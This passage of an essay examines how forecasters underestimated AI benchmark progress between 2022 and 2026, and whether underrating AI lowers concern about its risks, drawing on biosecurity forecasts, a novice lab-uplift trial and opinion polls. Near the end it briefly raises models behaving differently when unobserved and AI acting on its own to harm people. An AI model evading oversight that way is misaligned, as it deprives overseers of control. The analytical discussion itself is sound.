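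In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and these were much better. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41 percent chance to that score or a lower one. The MMLU result fell at his 66th. He had therefore expected slightly too much progress on MATH and slightly too little on MMLU. The forecast from Metaculus, a site that pools many people's predictions, was about as good.

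Hypermind's forecasters again predicted MMLU scores badly. In July 2022, their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5 percent. Steinhardt said at the time that this seemed too low, since combining two existing methods should already give about 74. The result was 86.4, far outside the range they thought likely. They had seen the same surprises as Steinhardt, so a year of bad misses evidently doesn't correct every forecaster's expectations.

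### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022, in which 169 participants forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, along with shorter-term developments in those fields. Some participants were experts on one of the subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate probability forecasts. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI later achieved.

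| Result that AI reached | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvements in language models lay behind all four results, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen, but that calculation assumes the results were independent. The experts made a smaller mistake in the same direction.

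Some of the superforecasters' error on MATH came from an outdated starting score rather than from anchoring. Around the time of the first round, a new model had just reached 50 percent, yet the superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55 percent. Many of them had apparently not heard the news or had not had time to use it, whereas the AI experts gave much higher forecasts. Someone who believes the best score is 7 percent can adjust sensibly from there and still end up far too low.

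### The forecasts for 2025

The best recent forecasts came from a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, in which 421 self-selected people predicted how far AI would get by the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually no more than five years. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so as a group they were unlikely to underrate AI.

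Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly accurate. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, they forecast 40 percent and the result was 40.7. Their forecast was nearly right for RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research, and too low for OSWorld, which tests simple computer use. They were furthest off on Cybench, which tests hacking, where they forecast 62 percent and the result was 82. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real software, was too high.

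A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Some said only that the test was hard, without extrapolating the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Both lines of reasoning lead to a low forecast, but the second rests on a wrong guess about companies rather than on an old score.

OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, which created something close to an experiment. The best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2 percent to about 24. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people made their forecasts before the announcement and 275 afterward. Epoch AI found that the early group's median was around 30 percent below the eventual result, and the later group's around 10 percent above it. The current score clearly influenced the forecasts. But o3 also showed how fast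 models were improving, which gave the later group good reason to expect more. That group also moved too far from its starting score, whereas anchoring predicts that forecasters will move too little.

The survey's largest underestimate was of revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The questionnaire had given the current figure as $4.7 billion, but part of that number dated from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow by a factor of about 3.4 (16 / 4.7), which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated number can therefore account for about two-fifths of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose nearly fivefold.

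### The expert panels and the results of 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a panel that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Results in 2026 have already exceeded several of the panel's forecasts for 2030.

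The median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75 percent by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 87 percent for an Anthropic model on the same tiers of problems. The best score was 94 percent by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, had forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026 and 97 percent for 2030. On the hardest tier, where models had solved under 10 percent of problems when the panel began, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent.

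Forecasts for a test of difficult programming proved wrong even sooner. In late 2025 the best models had each solved one of the 15 problems in the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, or about 7 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast 14 percent for 2026, or roughly one more problem within a year, and 33 percent for 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15, reaching the 2030 figure about five years early. A reader of the report pointed out that the earlier models had solved different problems, three in all, so the combined ability of AI had grown less than the jump from one to five suggests. That is a fair point about progress, but the question was about the best single model, and the forecast for that was far too low.

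In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

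These experts may have been following an old trend instead of staying close to an old score. Before 2024 time horizons grew about threefold a year, and later about tenfold. From late April to the end of December is 0.7 of a year, so the two rates give

1.5 × 3^0.7 ≈ 3.2 hours and 1.5 × 10^0.7 ≈ 7.5 hours.

The median forecast was 3.4 hours among the experts, 3.5 among the superforecasters and 3 among the public, all very close to what the slower trend implies. Todd describes a similar error in his own early forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two trends.

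### The Millennium Prize Problems

The panel's forecasts about mathematics seem to have been even further off, but the wording of the question makes them harder to score. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems, of which mathematicians had solved one by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another. Experts put the chance at 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040.

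Some people who gave low forecasts based them on what models could do at the time. One wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but seemed unable to do such creative work "at all". Others argued that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. About a year later, an OpenAI model solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It was the second of the seven to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

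Even so, a low forecast for 2027 will probably prove correct. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says so, and its rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2027 only a 2 percent chance for this reason. That number did not reflect a low opinion of AI. He put 2030 at 40 percent, twice the panel's median, partly because the head of Google DeepMind had said that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

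Forecasts without that rule missed more clearly. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. In 2025, Todd himself put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7 percent. The Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) stood at 38 percent in November 2025, which is too high for such a solution to be very surprising. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (Metaculus, 2024) had a median of December 2035 in June 2026, but only 17 people had answered, and the question requires both that the AI work independently and that the result be published in a peer-reviewed journal.

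### How far forecasters moved from the starting score

One way to compare these misses is to divide the change a forecaster expected by the change that took place:

(forecast − start) / (outcome − start).

A ratio of 0 means that the forecaster expected no change, and a ratio of 1 means that the forecast was exactly right. For OSWorld it is

(60 − 24.5) / (72.6 − 24.5) = 35.5 / 48.1 ≈ 0.74,

so the median forecaster expected about three-quarters of the improvement. The ratios in the table are new calculations from the published figures, not results that the contests or surveys reported. They cover the benchmark forecasts with a known starting score and an outcome late enough to compare.

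| Forecast | Start | Forecast score | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 0.13 |
| MMLU, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 44% | 57% | 68% | 0.54 |
| MMLU, June 2023 (Hypermind) | 68% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 0.24 |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
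| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 72% | 85% | 74.5% | 5.2 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, end of 2026 (experts) | 7% | 14% | at least 33% | at most 0.27 |

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scored *AI 2027*, the project's own scenario of very rapid progress. The scenario's ratio of predicted to actual gain, 5.2, looks very large because the actual score rose by only 2.5 points, and dividing by a small change exaggerates any error. The starting scores are also uncertain. If the forecasters for SWE-bench Verified started from o3's 71.7 percent instead of 55, their ratio rises from 1.27 to 1.77. The OSWorld ratio compares scores on different versions of the test, since its makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

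Eight of the ten ratios are below one. Anchoring would produce this pattern, because people who adjust too little from the current score cover only part of the distance to the outcome. But when a score rises, any forecast between the starting score and the outcome gives a ratio below one, whatever the forecaster's reasoning, so the ratio measures the size of an underestimate but can't be used to identify its cause.

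Giving similar forecasters different starting figures would be more informative. The panel did part of this by accident, when it gave a single group a figure that was later revised. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of American work hours people would spend with help from generative AI, and told respondents that the current figure was 2 percent, which came from an early draft of a study. A later version put the figure for November 2024 at about 4.1 percent. Todd reports that most forecasters expected 4 percent by the end of 2025 and that the result was 5.7. Doubling the revised figure would have given a forecast of about 8 percent, which is too high, so the questionnaire's number could explain the whole error. But trusting a research institute's figure is not irrational, unlike being influenced by a number from a wheel of fortune.

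### Other reasons for a low forecast

On some questions, Hypermind's software didn't let forecasters enter a distribution as wide as they wanted, which made results like 68 percent on MMLU look more shocking. But forecasters could still have moved the middle of their forecasts upward. Steinhardt had also paid a separate group, who used a tool without this limit, to predict MATH scores for 2026. In June 2022, a model reached a score at about the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026. The Hypermind page showed the current score beside each question, and one participant suspected that this held down the forecasts of people who knew little about the subject.

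Lack of knowledge explains some of the misses too. On average, experts in the 2022 tournament gave the four AI results about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. The public on the 2025 panel expected less progress than the experts. But Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists and other kinds of expert. If technical knowledge were the main protection against low forecasts, the computer scientists should have predicted more progress than the other experts. Steinhardt also knew the field well, yet he expected too little progress in 2021.

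A low forecast can also be a reasonable response to the evidence. When MATH came out, its creators reported that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Forecasters who believed them had good reason to keep their forecasts near 7 percent. Predicting little change is often sound. On the 38 resolved tournament questions, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events.

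A made-up example shows how sensible forecasts can produce low ratios. Suppose ten benchmarks all stand at 10 percent. On eight of them the best score will rise to 20 within a year, and on the other two a new method will raise it to 60. A forecaster who knows these odds but can't tell which benchmarks are which should give a median of 20 for each. The ratio will be exactly 1 on eight benchmarks and

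(20 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.2

on the other two. It is never above 1, although the forecaster has made no mistake. And if people write articles only about the two surprises, readers will think that forecasters always underestimate AI.

MATH in June 2022 looks like one of those two benchmarks, since a single model raised the score by more than 40 points in a day. But this excuse weakens with each jump. By late 2025 forecasters had seen several and should have given the next one a higher probability, as some evidently did. The experts who expected models to solve one more programming problem in a year are harder to defend, although they too disagreed widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 percent on that test by 2030.

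Some forecasters also got the cases where progress was fast right, but they received less attention. In July 2025, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, a small play-money market, gave a 57 percent chance that a model would reach that score by the end of 2026. That summer, the panel's median expert expected a score below 80 percent in 2030.

### Forecasts that were accurate or too high

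The forecasting site Metaculus provides the broadest check on whether people underestimate AI in general. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias in either direction. But forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that may have been chance.

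If forecasters generally stayed too close to current values, they should have underestimated computing power and papers as well as benchmark results. Some of the errors about computing arose because graphics chips were temporarily scarce and expensive during the pandemic. Even so, the difference between these forecasts and the benchmark forecasts suggests that forecasters were wrong about benchmarks in particular.

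Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about climate technology, which supports the same conclusion. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it turned out to be. A general habit of adjusting too little can't explain why the same people expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology.

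The forecasts for 2025 also included a large overestimate. The median respondent expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did, hardly more than the year before. *AI 2027* was too fast on most measures, and actual progress in 2025 was roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, as nearly everyone did.

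Cotra's forecasts for 2026 were a little too low overall. She had named five tasks that she gave AI an 80 percent chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave 20 percent. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December 31. In mid-August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) counted roughly three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones. AI had beaten a Pokémon game, could probably make a passable visual novel, and had solved every problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad. It had also proved theorems good enough for a top journal, though perhaps not written the papers. But nobody had shown an AI organizing a child's birthday party, and AI was far from being able to organize a wedding. Cotra judged that the milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster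 than she had predicted, mostly because of progress in mathematics.

Even an accurate forecast of a score can leave people expecting too much of AI. The median forecast for RE-Bench was nearly right, and by the end of 2025 the best model scored above the human expert baseline. But Epoch AI warns that a high score on RE-Bench doesn't mean AI can automate AI research. The test's tasks are tidy, give clear feedback and seldom run in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

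The panel also forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. Superforecasters expected this by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects to calling the superforecasters bullish, because many of them thought the test favored machines. The test includes many questions about weather, sports and financial data, and developers can enter new systems every two weeks until one succeeds by luck. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, found that AI forecasters had overtaken the general public but not the best human forecasters, so none of the three dates has yet proved too late.

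### Practices that help

The simplest remedy is to check the date of the starting figure. A forecaster who started from the AI companies' correct revenue or the newest MATH result would have avoided part of the error without reasoning differently. The date matters most when scores jump. In December 2024, a month-old FrontierMath score could be wrong by a factor of twelve.

It also helps to think in growth rates instead of points. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that, at low scores, a rise from 2 percent to 4 is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20. Someone who sees a score rise from 2 percent to 4 and then predicts 12 percent for a model at 10 is expecting progress to slow sharply. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that extended the current trend did at least as well as individual forecasters, and as well as their combined median. But the accuracy of such a rule depends on the period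 the trend is taken from. Extending the slow growth in MATH scores before 2022 would not have predicted the jump to 50 percent, and extending the older trend in time horizons would still have underestimated progress in 2026.

The median forecast of the tournament's participants was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Taking the median helps because people's separate mistakes partly cancel out, but it can't remove a mistake that they all share. For example, if everyone reads the same outdated figure at the top of a questionnaire, the median will be out of date too.

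In the survey about 2025, between 111 and 149 people per question also gave a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, these ranges contained the answer 81 percent of the time on average, close to the 80 percent expected. For revenue, they did so only 58 percent of the time. Respondents who chose to give ranges may have been more careful than the rest, but the benchmark result shows that people can judge their uncertainty well even when their best guess is inaccurate.

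Writing down forecasts and scoring them later may teach people to do better. Steinhardt improved greatly between 2021 and 2022, and Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his mistakes at the end of 2025. But both chose to share their experiences, and the Hypermind forecasters made the same kind of error twice even though they also saw their results. Mayland recommends a "pre-mortem", in which forecasters imagine that they were wrong and ask why. For the Millennium problems, he saw that he might overestimate their difficulty for a machine just because people find them hard. No study of these AI forecasts has tested whether the technique helps.

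Discussion can make forecasts worse. The 2022 tournament asked participants to persuade one another, and one question was how much the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost. Planned Obsolescence reports that both the experts and the superforecasters settled on about $100 million to $180 million, while Cotra expected a cost of $1 billion by 2025. Hadshar shows in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* that superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 34 to 91 percent. A reader of Cotra's review checked the earlier rounds and found that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters.

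## Perceived ability and attitudes to AI risk, 2022 to 2026

Someone who expects little of AI may also see little danger in it. If so, a person who pictures a bank's scripted chatbot would probably worry less about AI than a person who pictures a model that proves theorems. Voters who remember old chatbots might then support too few precautions. But worry also depends on whether people's jobs are at stake, whether they trust the companies that make the models, and how much risk they will accept.

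### Biologists who underrated the models

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent harm from dangerous organisms. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent. Participants then revised their estimates for cases in which language models reached certain levels of ability. If models could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, the median expert put the risk at 1.5 percent, five times as high.

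The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

A made-up expert shows how underrating the models can lower an estimate of risk. Suppose she gives models a 10 percent chance of matching the virologists in time. She puts the risk of an epidemic at 1.5 percent if they do and 0.17 percent if they don't. Her overall estimate is

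0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% ≈ 0.3%.

When she learns that a model has already matched the virologists, she should raise her estimate to 1.5 percent. She was wrong only about what models could do, but by her own reasoning, that error made her estimate of the risk a fifth of what it should have been.

Real experts don't seem to have revised their estimates so much. Later in 2025, after o3's result, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3 percent, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different mixes of participants, and some people may not have heard about o3. Others may have decided that a written test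 was poor evidence of danger, or that companies had improved their safeguards. Whatever the reason, people's answers to a hypothetical question may not predict how much they will worry when the event happens.

### A trial in which models helped less than expected

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models that score highly on biology tests also give people practical help. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that someone would need to master to reconstruct a virus. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading language models of the time as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and nobody taught the participants how to do the work.

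Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. This is weak evidence that models didn't help, because so few people finished that two more successes would have put the model group ahead, and the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit from the models of mid-2025 is therefore plausible, but a large one is unlikely.

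Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete the core tasks. The table shows the median forecasts.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Biosecurity experts expected models to take years longer than they did to match virologists on a test, yet forecasters in the same field overestimated how much practical help models would provide. A general habit of underrating AI can't explain both mistakes. Someone who read the latest test scores and stopped underestimating how well models do on tests might easily have gone on to overestimate their practical help.

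Hong and colleagues suggest that tests overstate how much models help beginners because experts write the questions. A beginner may not know what to ask and can't tell when an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The models also gave a lot of bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. Of the 77 people with models, only 29 ended up with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. With correct advice, more of the others might have succeeded despite their inexperience. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes.

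The trial's result was true of models from the summer of 2025, so citing it as proof that AI can't help a beginner in a laboratory is the same mistake as citing a chatbot from 2023. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience to stop people from misusing biology. Their argument draws on their own years in laboratories, but repeating the trial with current models would provide better evidence.

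### Forecasting accuracy and estimates of risk

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them.

This is more direct evidence for the hypothesis than the answers about virology tests, because the same people reported less risk after learning that models had helped less than they expected. But the survey had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing the results. Participants also saw one another's forecasts, which could have changed some of the estimates.

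Even the forecasters treated ability as only part of the risk. They considered a hypothetical later trial in which 25 percent of people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 percent of those without. This fivefold difference in success roughly doubled their median estimate of the risk, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. A dangerous outbreak also requires someone who wants to cause one or has a serious accident, and better laboratory advice doesn't make people more malicious.

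If underrating AI makes people complacent, the forecasters who best predict its progress should also be the most worried. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for the median superforecaster. The experts had also expected more progress on benchmarks, so the difference between the groups fits the hypothesis. Among individual participants, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on short-term questions and estimates of long-term risk. The experts may have given higher estimates for another reason, such as having chosen to work on AI because they thought it was dangerous.

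Parry and colleagues found something similar on a shorter timescale. The 15 people who forecast the trial most accurately gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18 percent in the first survey, a little below the 0.3 percent for all respondents. Estimates within both groups varied so widely that this difference means little.

Which group of forecasters looks more reliable also depends on the question. Superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on mathematics more than the experts did, but they were more accurate about the laboratory trial. Because the experts gave higher estimates of risk, someone who judged the two groups only by their mathematics forecasts would adopt a higher estimate than someone who judged them only by the trial. Neither result directly tests forecasts for 2100.

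### Worry among people who rarely use chatbots

Opinion polls are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. According to Pew figures in *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026), only about half of Americans used chatbots even occasionally in 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024. If people with little or outdated experience were complacent, many Americans should have been unconcerned.

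Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly chosen respondents, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. In Pew's survey of June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent more excited than concerned. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly.

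Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser breaks this down into 38 percent who were very concerned and 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

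The Quinnipiac, CBS and AP-NORC polls all appeared soon after the Anthropic researcher's resignation post. The post may have raised their figures, but it can't explain why Pew found so much concern in June.

Being worried about a threat is also different from thinking it is likely. A homeowner can be very concerned about fire and buy insurance against it while thinking the house will almost certainly never burn down. Quinnipiac asked about a future threat that AI "could potentially" pose, so someone who thinks chatbots are weak today could sensibly say yes. Answers depend on the wording too. In late 2025, the Anthropic Public Record presented people with 20 possible harms, and for all but three, a majority said they were not worried. Americans were more worried about people misusing AI than about AI "going rogue".

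### Daily users worry less

The Public Record, a survey of 51,993 members of the American public, also shows how worry about AI differs with use. Its respondents are separate from the 81,000 Claude users whom Anthropic interviewed for another study. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54 percent worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of people who didn't use AI at all. Forty-six percent of daily users at work worried that people will become unable to think for themselves, compared with 62 percent of those who never used AI at work. The roughly 6 percent of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the public about every harm on the list.

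If the simple hypothesis is correct, these differences should be reversed. Daily users are the least likely to picture an old chatbot when they think of AI, so they should rate AI's abilities highest and fear it most.

The hypothesis could still hold if people who don't use AI picture something stronger than a chatbot. Someone who has never used ChatGPT but has seen *The Terminator* may overrate AI and fear it for that reason. Daily users see it make mistakes, and may worry less because they think it is less capable.

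The laboratory trial provides a little support for this, and its evidence is unusual because Hong and colleagues randomly assigned who would use the models. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think that the models had helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. But the participants were attempting difficult laboratory work with the models of mid-2025, and an office worker who uses AI to summarize reports may have the opposite experience.

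Nearly two-thirds of people who used AI every day at work and at home described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30 percent of the public. They also trusted every institution in the survey, including AI companies, more than the public did. Anthropic suggests that their lower worry probably reflects this outlook. People who already feared AI may also have avoided using it.

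Anthropic's respondents came from an online panel that people sign up for, a weakness that the sample's size can't fix. Roser left out surveys of this kind, and he mentions one in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed with a claim that only 3 percent accepted when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel. The 16-point gap in worry about job loss is large, but it may be different in the whole population.

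Comparisons between countries produce the opposite pattern. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about AI, which the polling company Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". This can be true even if users are less worried than non-users everywhere. Suppose that in one country 60 percent of people use AI, and that 50 percent of users and 70 percent of others are worried. In a second country, 20 percent use it, and 30 percent of users and 40 percent of others are worried. The shares of worried people are then

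0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70% = 58% and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 40% = 38%.

People are more worried in the country with more AI users, although in both countries people who use AI tend to worry less. Something else about the first country, such as its news or job market, must explain the difference.

A better test would compare each person's estimate of AI's ability with that person's worries. The Public Record asked respondents how well AI could do 14 tasks at work and how much they worried about the 20 harms, so Anthropic already has the data for this comparison. Its published results instead show that the better people thought AI was at a kind of work, the more willing they were to have it involved in their own jobs. This doesn't suggest that a high opinion of AI generally makes people reject it.

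### Jobs, trust and politics

Job loss is the most common worry. In the Public Record, 64 percent of Americans were worried about it, and the share was nearly 10 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less. This gap fits the idea that people worry more when AI is good at what they do, since AI is better at office work than at most manual work.

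People can fear for their jobs for reasons unrelated to chatbots. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, says he could picture self-driving trucks running on the highway day and night. He could expect such a truck to replace him even if he had a low opinion of ChatGPT.

Some fears grow as people's opinion of AI's ability falls. In the Public Record, 52 percent were worried about misinformation, and a chatbot that often invents facts gives them more reason to worry than a reliable one. A patient may also object to a hospital's chatbot because they think it is stupid.

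Others rate AI highly and still don't want it. Three-quarters of Americans said AI was at least as good as people at research, but nearly half wanted no AI in their own work, even on the tasks where they thought it was most capable. They may enjoy the work, or think a person should be responsible for it. Distrust of AI companies is also widespread. Only 15 percent trusted them to decide how to develop and use AI, compared with 43 percent for independent experts. People who distrust the companies have reason to worry about their products, however capable those products are.

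Politics has also come to influence attitudes to AI risk. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives had this concern in 2023, compared with 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives in 2026. Models improved equally for both groups, so improvement alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. Liberals may have heard more about the improvement, but they may also have been reacting to President Trump, who opposed slowing AI development. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026.

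### The argument from weakness

Some opponents of strict AI rules argue that language models are only autocomplete, the feature that suggests the next word on a phone, and so can't be dangerous. A more careful version of the argument is that controlling advanced AI is not yet urgent. In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that before rushing to control machines much smarter than people, researchers needed at least a hint of how to build one smarter than a house cat.

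LeCun's version depends on the forecast that capable systems are far away. If they are, it is reasonable, since rules written too early may be wrong about the technology and may protect large companies from competitors. But forecasts of this kind have often been wrong. Participants in the biosecurity survey expected models to take at least five years to match the virologists, but models did so within a few months.

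The autocomplete version has a different problem, because it judges what a model's text can help someone do by how the model produces it. Hong and colleagues counted how many people completed the tasks, so they didn't have to decide whether a model understands biology. Their method can raise or lower an estimate of risk, and in this case it lowered it.

Nobody can test a model in every situation, so predicting what it will do in a new one requires some theory of how it works. Whether a model has stable goals, for example, affects how it might behave when nobody is watching. Calling the model "autocomplete" doesn't settle whether it has such goals, because the word describes one stage of training, and later training can change how the model behaves.

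### The argument from illusion

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the people who warn about AI risk have themselves been fooled. They say that those who fear AI will destroy humanity and those who promise it will solve every problem share a belief in an all-powerful machine. On this view, the warnings are an ELIZA effect. People read fluent text, imagine a mind behind it, and then fear what that mind might want. Bender and Hanna think the warnings make the companies' products look more powerful than they are and distract from harms already happening, such as surveillance, discrimination and the poor treatment of workers who label training data.

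Their diagnosis may be right about some people. Blake Lemoine inferred that LaMDA had feelings from what it wrote, and someone could infer in the same way that a model wants power. But the diagnosis doesn't fit the biosecurity experts, who were considering what a person might do with a model's help. A model can give dangerous advice without having a mind or wishes. Even an AI that acted on its own could do damage without wanting anything in the human sense, as a computer virus can.

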